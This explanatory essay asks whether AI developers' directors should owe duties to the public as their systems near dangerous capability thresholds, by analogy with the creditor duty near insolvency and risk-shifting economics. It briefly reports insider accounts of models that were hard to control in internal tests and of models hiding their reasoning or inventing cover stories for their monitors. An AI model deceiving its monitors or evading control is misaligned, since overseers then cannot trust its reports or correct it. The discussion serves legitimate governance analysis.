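# Should AI developers' legal duties shift as their systems approach dangerous capability thresholds?

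## Companies, insolvency and capability thresholds

Directors ordinarily run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. When the company is insolvent or close to it, the law in many countries requires them also to consider its creditors, the people and firms it owes money to. This creditor duty is an example of a duty shift, a legal rule that changes whose interests directors must weigh once a stated condition holds. Some AI companies' systems are approaching capabilities that could do great harm to outsiders, and a duty shift could require those companies' directors to consider the public's interests as that point nears.

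### Owners and creditors

A company is a legal person that owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. Its shareholders have limited liability, which means that they can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors cannot claim their houses or savings if the company fails to pay its debts. Creditors include banks, bondholders and suppliers with unpaid invoices. They also include accident victims with claims for damages against the company, who are called involuntary creditors because they never agreed to lend it anything.

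When a company closes, creditors are paid first and shareholders get whatever is left. Suppose, ignoring interest, that shareholders put £10 million into a business and lenders put in £90 million. If the assets are worth £130 million, the lenders get their £90 million back and the shareholders keep £40 million. If the assets are worth only £60 million, the shareholders lose their £10 million and the lenders lose £30 million. Shareholders therefore keep any value above £90 million, while the lenders bear any shortfall below it.

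Shareholders are paid last, which is also the usual argument for putting their interests first while the company is healthy. *Misalignment* (Schwarcz 2016), a law review article on risk-taking by large financial firms, explains the reasoning. No contract can specify everything a manager should do, so someone has to monitor managers, and shareholders have the best reason to do it because they receive whatever is left over. Managers also benefit from having a single goal. The argument is much weaker when nothing is likely to be left over.

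A company is insolvent in the cash-flow sense when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, and in the balance-sheet sense when its liabilities exceed its assets. It can fail either test and pass the other. For example, a property firm may own valuable land but have no money for this month's wages. A company can also pass both tests and still be in some danger. Hailsham Chambers' *BTI v Sequana Case Note* describes a company called AWA that paid a large dividend while solvent in both senses. AWA also had long-term liabilities of uncertain size, including, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, a share of the cost of cleaning up a polluted river. AWA faced a real risk of insolvency at some unknown date, although insolvency was not probable. Almost ten years later it went into administration, the British procedure in which an outside manager takes over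 a company in financial trouble.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the company and its senior executives. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which the law places on someone who undertakes to act for another's benefit. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) uses the American case *Meinhard v. Salmon* to show how strict these duties can be. Two men had leased and developed a New York property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered one of them a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling his partner. The court held that he had to disclose the opportunity and let his partner share in it.

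Courts police disloyalty of that kind closely but are far more lenient about bad decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they generally do not review the merits of what a board decides. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) finds some form of the rule in most jurisdictions. As Schwarcz describes it, the rule protects even a negligent decision if the director acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, although some versions do not protect gross negligence. One reason for the rule is that people who know a decision turned out badly tend to judge it harshly. Another is that an outside director's fee is tiny compared with the damages a court could award, so good candidates would stay away without protection. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (Ahern, 2026) describes boards as "pretty watertight from challenge" under the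 duty to act in the company's best interests when they decide how to adopt AI.

Because of this deference, an AI developer's board that holds back a dangerous model at great cost will probably win if shareholders sue, provided it honestly believed that caution served the company. A board that releases the model will probably win too, so the law permits restraint but does little to require it. Many directors may not realise they have this freedom. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) follows the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales in arguing that boards wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value, and that this belief is one reason companies shed their social commitments over time.

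Some developers have chosen a different legal form, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. OpenAI has run its business through one since October 2025. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have yet to define what the balance requires. The form itself also doesn't give the public benefit more weight as a company's systems become more dangerous. OpenAI has gone somewhat further, because its mission is meant to take priority in safety and security decisions, but that priority depends on the subject of the decision and comes from one company's own structure.

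### Thresholds and the position in December 2026

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which its developer, or the law, requires extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might declare that once a model can guide a person without scientific training through making a dangerous virus, nobody outside the company may use it until certain protections are in place. Several developers publish such thresholds in policies known as safety frameworks. Accountants can try to calculate whether a company is insolvent, because insolvency is defined in money, but someone has to test a model's abilities to find out whether it has reached a capability threshold.

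*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may hold back even at a cost, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The sources are anonymous, and their accounts are better evidence of what insiders believe than of how dangerous the models are. Still, they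 describe the choice that a shift in legal duties would govern. Anthropic has listed on Nasdaq, so its directors now make that choice on behalf of public shareholders.

### Earlier proposals

Nobody appears to have worked out the insolvency analogy for AI developers at length in print, so the argument has to be assembled from company law, finance and AI governance. The closest existing argument is about banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to align bank managers with investors, assuming that investors would oppose reckless projects. Schwarcz objects that a project can be a good bet for investors and a bad one for the public, because much of the damage from a large bank's collapse falls on outsiders. The article therefore proposes a "public governance duty" that would require managers of systemically important financial firms to refrain from excessive risks that could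 cause systemic harm to the public. Iceland already has a statute that appears to require the managers of some financial firms to run them in the interests of the entire economy as well as the shareholders.

Schwarcz's duty differs from the one under discussion in two ways. It attaches when an official body designates a firm as systemically important, and it does not grow as a danger approaches. It also covers only risks that could make the firm itself fail. That limit makes sense for a bank, because its failure causes the harm, but an AI company could release something disastrous and remain solvent.

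Armour and Gordon (2013), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argue that diversified shareholders lose across their whole portfolios when a major bank causes a crisis, so the usual protection for business judgment encourages more risk than even shareholders should want. They propose personal liability for officers and directors of such firms.

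Writers on AI companies have mostly worked with existing duties. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies Delaware's duty of oversight to companies that build self-improving AI without adequate monitoring, and treats the missing monitoring as a deliberate saving. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Friedman (2025), in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, proposes that frontier AI firms share residual liability, giving each a reason to monitor the others. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the law must change as companies approach artificial general intelligence, but the change it recommends is to grant AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to hold property. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, is the most sceptical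 that directors' duties need rebuilding. Petrin accepts that the details of those duties are unsettled for AI, but argues that AI "does not yet transform" the system. Petrin's *Corporate Accountability for AI* suggests that successful lawsuits over AI harms can be warning signs that call for closer attention from the board, so the board's duty would rise with evidence of danger, but only after someone had been hurt.

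### The argument in five premises

The case for a duty shift needs all five of the following.

1. Near a capability threshold, a developer's owners keep the gains from pressing on while the public bears most of the possible loss. Limited liability has this effect whenever a company could do more harm than the company is worth. The likeness to insolvency is imperfect, however. Shareholders in a failing company have almost nothing left to lose, whereas shareholders in a thriving AI developer have a great deal, and on Armour and Gordon's reasoning a wider catastrophe would hit their other investments too. The premise would be in trouble if those fears already made owners cautious, or if courts could make developers pay in full for the damage they did.

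2. Directors can recognise the approach to a threshold in time to act. Mills's sources offer some support, since insiders evidently think that they have noticed something. The same sources describe advanced models that hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them, which would make tests least reliable when they mattered most. The law could make matters worse. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, and a duty that began only with actual knowledge would give directors one more reason not to look. If companies usually discovered that a system had crossed a threshold only afterwards, the premise would be false.

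3. The public can be a beneficiary, with someone to enforce its interest. A company can list its creditors and put a sum beside each name. The public is much harder to pin down, and Latsonas doubts that OpenAI's stated "fiduciary duty to humanity" is narrow enough to bind anyone. Shareholders will not fill the gap. As Schwarcz observes, they have no interest in suing managers for pushing harm onto outsiders, and the article's draft statute therefore lets a government agency sue, or a private citizen in the agency's name for a share of the proceeds. The harder objection concerns the public's own divisions. Patients waiting for a medicine that a new model might find want something different from people who fear the weapon it might help to build. If directors could defend any decision as good for some part of the public, the duty would constrain nothing.

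4. A court can judge continuing against stopping. Schwarcz shows what the comparison might look like for a bank. A project has an 80% chance of earning investors $50 million and a 20% chance of losing them $20 million, so its expected value to them is $36 million. If the project fails, there is a 10% chance that the bank fails with it, at a cost to the public of $500 million. The expected public cost is 20% × 10% × $500 million, or $10 million, and the project may go ahead. Raise the public cost to $1.5 billion and the expected figure becomes $30 million, too close to $36 million for comfort; at $1.8 billion the two are equal. Everything hangs on a number that Schwarcz would have regulators supply, perhaps from the estimated price of a bailout. No bailout offers a comparable price for an AI catastrophe. A court might fall back on asking whether the directors followed a careful procedure,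 but the premise would fail if any board could satisfy that test by commissioning the right report.

5. Shifting the duty changes behaviour for the better, at an acceptable cost in moral hazard (the tendency to take more risk when protected from the consequences), and adds something that regulation and liability do not. There is awkward evidence on behaviour. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which already had a charter to enforce, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the reversal to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace. Both had a stake in future profits, and a change in what directors owe would leave that stake untouched. The staff Mills spoke to in 2026 seem to pull the other way, so a cautious board might now find more allies. As for what the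 duty would add, Schwarcz argues that detailed rules lag behind innovation, while managers have, or must go and get, current information about what they are building. The law professor Roberto Tallarita, whose views Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports, thinks that no corporate device can replace government control of catastrophic risks for long. Developers also owe reasonable care already to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, as another Lawfare article explains. If that obligation, together with regulation, gave directors the same reasons to hold back, a new duty would mostly create work for lawyers.

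## Why companies near insolvency take excessive risks, and whether AI companies do too

The first premise is that owners near a capability threshold have the wrong incentives. It draws on a problem economists have studied in indebted companies since the 1970s. Their account shows what an AI developer would need to have in common with a failing company for the comparison to work.

### How debt distorts an owner's choices

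Jensen and Meckling (1976) argued that nobody owns a large company by putting in $10,000 and borrowing $100 million because no lender would agree to it. An owner with so little at stake would look for projects with enormous payoffs, even very unlikely ones, because the owner would collect most of the winnings and the lenders would absorb most of the losses. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. Economists call this behaviour risk shifting.

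Suppose a company owes £90 million and must choose between two projects, which are all it has. The safe project will certainly bring in £100 million, so the lenders get their £90 million and the owners keep £10 million. The risky project has a 40% chance of bringing in £200 million and a 60% chance of bringing in nothing. It is worth only £80 million on average, but the owners prefer it. They have a 40% chance of keeping £110 million, which is worth £44 million to them on average, while the lenders' average falls from £90 million to £36 million. Jensen and Meckling's formula for the owners' gain is

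S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

where S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the whole company, with 1 for the safe project and 2 for the risky one. Here the owners gain £34 million, which is the £54 million that the lenders lose minus the £20 million that disappears altogether.

Lenders who expect the owners to pick the risky project will lend only £36 million in return for the promise of £90 million. The owners then have £36 million in cash and shares worth £44 million, or £80 million in all. If they could make a believable promise to choose the safe project, they would have £100 million. The owners therefore bear the £20 million loss themselves, which gives them a reason to accept contract terms that limit dividends or further borrowing. Jensen and Meckling doubted that such terms could remove the problem. To protect lenders completely, a contract would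 have to cover most of what the company does, and the lenders would practically be managing it.

Debt can also make owners invest too little, a problem known as debt overhang that Myers (1976) analysed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*. Suppose a company owes £8 million and can make a £10 million investment that would produce £15 million. The investment would create £5 million of value, but shareholders would refuse to fund it because lenders would take the first £8 million of the proceeds, leaving shareholders only £7 million. Myers thought the problem applied to ordinary spending on maintenance, research and training as well as to large projects, and he saw little hope of solving it by contract. Limited liability prevents lenders from forcing shareholders to put in more money, and managers can always claim that an investment looked unpromising.

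The damage either problem does is harder to quantify. *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (Becker and Strömberg, 2012) observed that even the existence of these costs was not well established, although its own measurements suggested that the conflicts are real.

### Credit Lyonnais and footnote 55

In *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland, N.V. v. Pathe Communications Corporation* (1991), Chancellor William Allen had to decide who lawfully sat on the board of the film studio MGM. The financier Giancarlo Parretti had bought the studio in November 1990 for about $1.3 billion, nearly all of it other people's money. Almost immediately, MGM struggled to pay its bills. It fell so far behind with suppliers that it could not market *Thelma & Louise* properly, and after five months creditors forced it into bankruptcy court. Credit Lyonnais, which had provided more than half of the purchase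 money, agreed to lend another $145 million on condition that the film executive Alan Ladd run the studio. Parretti kept interfering, and in June 1991 the bank removed him from the board.

Parretti complained that Ladd's team had been disloyal to the studio's controlling owner by stalling asset sales he needed to pay down debt and regain control. Allen disagreed because Ladd's team could reasonably suspect that Parretti would accept fire-sale prices, and because a board "in the vicinity of insolvency" owed its duty to the corporate enterprise and was not merely the shareholders' agent. The worry in this dispute was that an owner under pressure would sell too cheaply, not that anyone was gambling the bank's money on a long shot. The gambling example comes from a hypothetical company in footnote 55 of Allen's opinion.

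That company's only asset is a $51 million court judgment against someone who can pay. The other side has appealed. The company's only debt is $12 million owed to bondholders.

| Result of the appeal | Chance | Judgment is worth | Bondholders get | Shareholders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 25% | $51m | $12m | $39m |
| Reduced | 70% | $4m | $4m | nothing |
| Overturned | 5% | nothing | nothing | nothing |
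| Average | | $15.55m | $5.8m | $9.75m |

Allen gives the odds, the value of the judgment and the shareholders' $9.75 million, and the bondholders' figures follow from those. If the other side offered to settle for $12.5 million or $17.5 million, the bondholders would welcome either offer, because it would repay them in full and spare them a 75% chance of default. The shareholders would receive $0.5 million or $5.5 million, respectively. Both are less than the $9.75 million that the appeal is worth to them on average, so they would probably refuse both offers unless they particularly disliked risk.

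The company as a whole does best by accepting the best offer above $15.55 million and rejecting anything below it. On the same figures, shareholders would hold out for more than $21.75 million, while bondholders would be better off with anything above $5.8 million. The directors should therefore turn down $12.5 million, even though the bondholders would want to accept it, and take $17.5 million, even though the shareholders would want to refuse it.

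The footnote also gives two different values for the shares. Allen first subtracts the $12 million debt from $15.55 million and gets $3.55 million, then calculates that continuing the appeal is worth $9.75 million to the shareholders. The difference of $6.2 million is the amount the bondholders can expect to lose if the appeal goes ahead. Limited liability shifts that loss from the shareholders to the bondholders, which is why the shareholders favor the gamble.

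### An AI company with the same problem

A hypothetical AI developer worth $400 billion must decide whether to continue with a powerful new system. If all goes well, the company will be worth $50 billion more. But with probability p, the system does $10 trillion of harm, and the company pays everything it has to the victims and closes.

In billions of dollars, the owners gain on average as long as

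(1 − p) × 50 > p × 400

which simplifies to 50 > 450p, so p must be below about 11%. For society the whole $10 trillion counts, because the company's payment moves $400 billion to the victims without making the harm any smaller. Society gains on average as long as

(1 − p) × 50 > p × 10,000

which requires p to be below 50 ÷ 10,050, or about 0.5%. Between 0.5% and 11%, a board that serves only the owners should continue and a board that counts everyone's losses should stop. At 5%, for instance, continuing is worth $27.5 billion to the owners on average and costs society about $450 billion.

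Harm on that scale is conceivable. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) uses the coronavirus pandemic for comparison, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. He also mentions Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. If $125 billion were the worst that could happen, the invented company could pay in full, and the owners and society would both want to stop when p reached about 29%. Their interests conflict only because some disasters would be too large for the company to pay for.

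The probability is much harder to estimate than the harm. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5%. That number lies inside the gap, but it covers everything any developer might ever build. The chance that one decision by one company leads to disaster must usually be far smaller, and nobody knows how to measure it. If it is below 0.5%, the owners and society want the same thing, so there is no conflict for a duty shift to correct.

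The example also leaves out benefits to everyone except the owners. Users often gain more from a product than they pay for it, and a system that speeds up medical research could help people who never buy it. If continuing were worth $500 billion to society, society's limit would rise from 0.5% to almost 5%. At $1.25 trillion it would equal the owners' 11%, and above that the owners would be more cautious than society should want. So the premise holds only if the harm owners don't pay for outweighs the benefits they can't charge for. That seems likely for a system whose main new ability is designing viruses, but much less obvious for one that is also excellent at chemistry.

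Debt overhang has a counterpart here too. Suppose the developer could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That would be worth about $10 billion to society but only about $450 million to the owners. The owners would refuse, as Myers's shareholders refuse a good investment, because they would pay the whole cost and other people would get most of the benefit. A duty that covered only decisions to release or withhold a system would not address this problem, since a board can underfund safety research for years without making a major decision.

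In Allen's footnote 55 example, the bondholders are owed $12 million whatever the directors do, so directors who maximize the value of the company's assets automatically take the bondholders into account. The hypothetical AI developer's victims are owed nothing until a disaster happens, and the decision to continue might create their claims. A board that only maximized the company's value would therefore ignore the $9.6 trillion that the company could never pay. A duty to the "corporate enterprise" would not be enough for AI, because directors would also have to count losses that never appear in the company's accounts.

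### Rich companies and the cap on losses

The owners of a leading AI developer have far more to lose than those of a failing company, which makes them more careful. With the same $50 billion gain and $10 trillion harm, the owners of a company worth $4 billion have a financial interest in continuing unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 93%. That limit falls to 11% for a company worth $400 billion and 1.2% for one worth $4 trillion, but it would match society's limit only if the company were worth $10 trillion. The conflict arises because owners can lose no more than their company is worth, and it gets worse as the company nears insolvency.

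Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the classic argument, by the economist Steven Shavell: such a party will disregard any liability beyond its assets, since it will never have to pay that part. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. However, a company that expects it would go bankrupt after an accident may spend more freely on preventing one, because any money it saved would then go to the victims anyway. Trout, following Shavell, thinks this matters little for unlikely catastrophes.

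Whether leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability. Trout asked whether they could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay. Many start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it by raising more money from investors. Those figures have quickly become dated, and Anthropic's stock-market listing gives it another way to raise cash. The $20 billion is also not an estimate of how much damage an accident could do, and none of these companies could pay for damage on the scale of the pandemic.

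A capability threshold does not mark the point at which a company could do more harm than it could pay for. Many providers of AI legal advice are young companies with limited funds, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* treats them as judgment-proof, although giving bad legal advice is not a catastrophic capability. A very rich company, by contrast, might reach a threshold for some moderately harmful ability and still be able to compensate everyone it hurt. A developer can also avoid paying for harm that it could afford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images created without the victim's consent, which cause the victim psychological and social harm. Victims who cannot identify who was responsible or prove their case will go uncompensated, however wealthy the developer is.

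A company becomes insolvent when its assets fall below its debts. An AI developer can face the same shortfall even with record sales, if the possible claims against it grow larger than its assets. A capability threshold is at best a rough sign that this has happened. It works best for abilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, where the possible harm is greater than any company's assets.

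### Lenders can bargain and the public cannot

A bank that distrusts a borrower can charge more interest, demand collateral or refuse to lend, but the people who might suffer from an AI disaster have no contract through which to protect themselves. Barondes (2007), in *Fiduciary Duties in Distressed Corporations*, makes a similar distinction in insolvency law, noting that the argument for leaving creditors to negotiate their own protection assumes voluntary deals and does not fit involuntary creditors. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt strangers. Customers who learn that a product is unsafe can buy another one, which gives the seller a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. Strangers can't put this pressure on the seller because they aren't buying from it.

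Even lenders with contracts, lawyers and good reason to be suspicious can fail to protect themselves from a determined owner. *Bankruptcy Hardball* (Ellias and Stark, 2020) describes how the American pet-shop chain PetSmart, deep in financial trouble and owing about $9 billion, moved nearly $2 billion of value out of its creditors' reach. About $900 million went to shareholders, and another $750 million went to a subsidiary that did not have to repay the debt. PetSmart's bonds then rose in price, probably because the bondholders had expected worse. Ellias and Stark chose their cases to illustrate aggressive tactics, and Stark has represented creditors in several of the other cases, so the article does not show how common such conduct is.

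The comparison with creditors understates the problem in one respect. Lenders who foresee risk shifting charge for it, so the owners bear the cost, but the public cannot charge the company in advance for the risk of a disaster, even one they foresee. Someone could therefore believe that the public needs special help from directors even if banks do not.

### Owners who would suffer too

Founders, employees and investors also live in the world that their systems might damage, so they would bear some of the losses too. For some investors, this makes a large difference. Suppose an index fund owns 1% of every listed company, including the hypothetical developer, and the disaster would cut the other companies' combined value by $3 trillion. The fund would gain $0.5 billion if all goes well and lose $34 billion if the disaster happens, so it should want the developer to stop once the chance of disaster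 passes about 1.4%. Armour and Gordon make this argument about banks, and here the fund's other holdings close most of the gap between the owners' threshold of 11% and society's 0.5%.

It does much less for a founder whose fortune is nearly all in one company. If the $10 trillion were spread evenly over the world's eight billion people, the founder's share would be about $1,250, which is tiny compared with the billions that the shares might gain. A lethal catastrophe is different because the founder could die too. But even a founder who took that danger very seriously might weigh only their own life and their family's against a very large gain, and leave out the billions of other people who could die.

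Competition can remove any remaining caution. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race between two developers in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts both equally. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first company to deploy its system wins $50 billion if nothing goes wrong, but there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe costing each company $5 trillion, whichever of them deploys.

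- If a company deploys first, its average result is 95% × $50 billion minus 5% × $5 trillion, a loss of $202.5 billion.
- If it waits and its rival deploys, it wins nothing and faces the same catastrophe, an average loss of $250 billion.

Each company is better off deploying first, although both would be far better off if neither deployed. Each expects the same loss from the catastrophe whether it deploys first or waits, so a larger catastrophe would not make either company wait. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

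The result depends on the bleak assumption that the rival will deploy anyway and just as dangerously. If waiting gave the rival time to make its system safer, or persuaded it to wait as well, the risk of catastrophe would again affect the decision to deploy. Tan mentions an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the parties can still choose whether to race, and both can settle into restraint once the expected damage exceeds the advantage of going first.

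Some developers do appear to reason in Tan's way. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, saying he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots until he concluded that they would arrive with or without him and decided he would rather participate than watch. Trout guesses that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only a hunch, but it deserves some weight because Trout had to change his mind to reach it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), his earlier paper, treated the judgment-proof problem as the industry's main distortion. He now thinks other forces matter at least as much, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence.

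If he is right, limited liability explains only part of the danger, and shifting legal duties would do less to reduce it. A founder who believes that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand will continue whether the law requires him to serve shareholders or the public. Directors in Tan's race would have a similar excuse, because they could honestly weigh the public's interests and still conclude that a rival would cause the same catastrophe if they stopped. A duty to the public could restrain them only if it also bound their main rivals, or if they had good reason to think that their own delay would make the disaster less likely.

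## How the law redirects directors' duties near insolvency

British law protects the creditors of a struggling company much as the proposal would protect the public. Directors must consider creditors' interests, but they may still honestly decide to keep trading. Judges developed the rule case by case, and the country's highest court did not confirm it until 2022.

### From West Mercia to Sequana

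The rule entered English law through a case about a £4,000 payment. Phillips, who argued the West Mercia case for the winning side, recounts it with Arnold and Kok in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*. A Mr Dodd was a director of West Mercia Safetywear and of its parent company, both of which were insolvent. Shortly before the companies went into liquidation, in which an outsider sells a company's assets and shares out the proceeds, Dodd moved £4,000 from West Mercia's bank account to the parent's. The parent could not return the money, so West Mercia's liquidator asked the courts to make Dodd repay it himself.

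The trial judge refused because the payment had settled a debt West Mercia owed. In 1987 the Court of Appeal disagreed. It adopted an Australian judge's reasoning that an insolvent company's assets are "in a practical sense" its creditors' assets. The court ordered Dodd to pay because he had disregarded the interests of West Mercia's creditors as a whole.

West Mercia was already insolvent when the money was transferred, so the case did not settle what directors owe while a company is only approaching insolvency. That was the main question in the UK Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022), the case about AWA and the polluted river.

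AWA's difficulties went back to 1978, when a subsidiary of the tobacco group BAT bought two paper-coating businesses in Wisconsin. According to Taylor Wessing (2019), those businesses had extensively polluted the Lower Fox River. BAT promised the seller that it would cover the resulting liabilities if its subsidiary failed to. AWA, which began as the subsidiary's holding company, had to reimburse BAT for part of anything BAT paid. AWA had stopped trading by the end of 2008, according to Gatehouse Chambers' *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana S.A* (2022). It still had an investment contract worth up to $250 million and some old insurance policies, and its only shareholder, Sequana, owed it €585 million.

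AWA's directors then paid Sequana two dividends, €443 million in December 2008 and €135 million in May 2009, which cancelled nearly all of that debt. They followed the statutory procedure, and AWA's accounts included their best estimate of the clean-up costs. The estimate later proved far too low. AWA went into administration in October 2018, and BTI, a company that had taken over AWA's legal claims, tried to recover €135 million from the directors.

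### When the duty begins

All five judges agreed that the creditor duty exists and that AWA's directors did not owe it in May 2009. BTI had argued that the duty begins once a company faces a real, rather than remote, risk of insolvency. AWA did face a real risk, but the judges held that this was not enough to trigger the duty.

Lord Briggs, who wrote the majority judgment, would start the duty in either of two situations:

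- The company is insolvent or bordering on insolvency, which he explained as an insolvency "just round the corner and going to happen".
- An insolvent liquidation or administration is probable, even if the company can still pay its debts today.

The Court of Appeal had used a slightly different trigger, the probability of insolvency. Lord Briggs thought this too broad because insolvency can be temporary. A company might miss its payments this month, then collect a large invoice next month and survive. His example, quoted in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA & Ors* (Wiss-Carline, 2026), was the pandemic. In March 2020 the directors of many travel and hospitality companies must have seen a real risk of insolvency, but only some of those companies would go into liquidation.

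The judges also had more general reasons for a late trigger. While a company is stable, its shareholders have most at stake in how directors run it, and what is good for them is normally good for creditors too. Most creditors chose to deal with the company and could have asked for security. Lord Briggs added that limited liability exists to encourage risk-taking, so some creditors will inevitably lose money. According to Tubbs (2022), in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA & Ors*, the trial judge also worried that directors might have to put creditors first for a very long time. AWA's pollution liability was the sort that can last for decades.

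The judges differed on whether the duty depends on what directors know. The majority held that it begins only when directors know, or ought to know, that the company has reached one of the two situations. Lord Reed and Lady Arden left the point open. The question matters most when a company is in much worse shape than its accounts suggest. On the majority's view, the duty has not begun for directors who reasonably relied on those accounts. If the company's condition alone is enough, they may have been under the duty without realising it. Directors cannot avoid the duty simply by not looking, because the majority's test includes what they ought to know, and Lady Arden said that they should keep themselves informed about the company's finances.

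Much of this is not firmly settled, because the judges needed only to reject the real-risk trigger to decide the case. Hailsham Chambers therefore classes their statements about when the duty begins and when creditors come first as obiter, meaning they do not strictly bind later courts.

### How much weight creditors get

Once the duty begins, directors must consider creditors' interests, give them appropriate weight and balance them against shareholders' interests where the two conflict. The worse the company's difficulties, the more weight creditors' interests carry. When an insolvent liquidation or administration becomes inevitable, creditors' interests come first, because shareholders no longer have anything of value in the company.

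No judge quantified the sliding scale. Lady Arden warned against taking the image too literally, because a company may not slide steadily towards insolvency and a single event can make it insolvent overnight. She would also have gone further than her colleagues by requiring directors to avoid materially harming creditors as well as to consider them. Her warning about sudden changes would apply at least as much to an AI developer, because a new model can turn out to be far more capable than the previous one.

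The Court of Appeal had thought creditors should come first as soon as a company became insolvent. The Supreme Court disagreed because insolvent companies often recover, and directors need some freedom to attempt a rescue. Continuing to trade can be the best way to get creditors paid, even if it puts more of their money at risk. A dividend is harder to justify because it moves money from the company to its shareholders. The Supreme Court held that paying one can breach the creditor duty even when it satisfies the ordinary rules on dividends.

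The name "creditor duty" is slightly misleading, because directors owe the duty to the company. Near insolvency, the company's interests include those of its creditors as a whole, so the content of the directors' existing duty of loyalty changes. An unpaid supplier therefore cannot use the duty to sue a director for its own invoice. The claim belongs to the company, and a liquidator or administrator will often bring it. Any money recovered goes to the company. Treating creditors as a group also spares directors from tracking individual creditors, who change as the company pays bills and incurs new ones.

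Shareholders can ordinarily forgive directors for a breach of duty, but they cannot forgive a breach of the creditor duty. Without that exception the duty would often be worthless. AWA's only shareholder, for example, had received the dividend and could have forgiven the directors for paying it. The Supreme Court did not decide exactly when, before insolvency, shareholders lose the power to forgive.

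### Singapore's three stages

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Foo Kian Beng v OP3 International Pte Ltd (in liquidation)* (2024) involved a much smaller business, an interior design company that had fitted out a dental clinic for S$158,010. The clinic flooded twice, mould grew on the walls, and the clinic sued OP3 for about S$1.8 million. During the lawsuit, Foo Kian Beng, OP3's only director and shareholder, had the company pay him dividends and repay money he had lent it. The clinic won S$534,189. OP3 never paid, a court ordered its liquidation in 2020, and the liquidator sued Foo.

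Foo said he had expected OP3 to win, and he produced a 2015 email in which a lawyer told him the company had a strong defence. The email contained no details, and Foo admitted that he did not know for certain what had caused the second flood. The trial judge found that he could not reasonably have believed OP3 would face no liability at all, and ruled against him. Foo appealed and lost.

AWA and OP3 each paid their shareholders while facing a claim of uncertain size. OP3's director, Foo, was held liable and AWA's directors were not, largely because the claim against OP3 was likely to succeed and large enough to make the company insolvent, whereas AWA's insolvency was only a possibility.

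Singapore's courts had described the trigger as being "perilously close" to insolvency, in a "parlous financial position" or "of doubtful solvency", and it was unclear exactly how these differed. In this case, the appeal judges replaced these descriptions with three stages.

| The company's position | What its directors must do |
|---|---|
| Solvent and able to pay its debts | Usually serve the shareholders, though defrauding creditors is still a breach |
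| Imminently likely to be unable to pay its debts | Take creditors into account. Courts will respect an honest rescue attempt but look hard at payments that help only shareholders or directors |
| Insolvency proceedings inevitable | Avoid any transaction that benefits only shareholders or themselves at creditors' expense |

A court first decides objectively which stage the company had reached. It then asks whether the director honestly believed he was acting in the company's best interests, and it will doubt him if no sensible person could have believed that.

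The first step also covers the effects of the challenged decision. If a bet is going to leave a healthy company unable to pay its debts, the directors must consider creditors before making it. An AI version would need the same feature. Otherwise, directors could approve the training run that creates a dangerous system and then point out that no such system existed when they voted.

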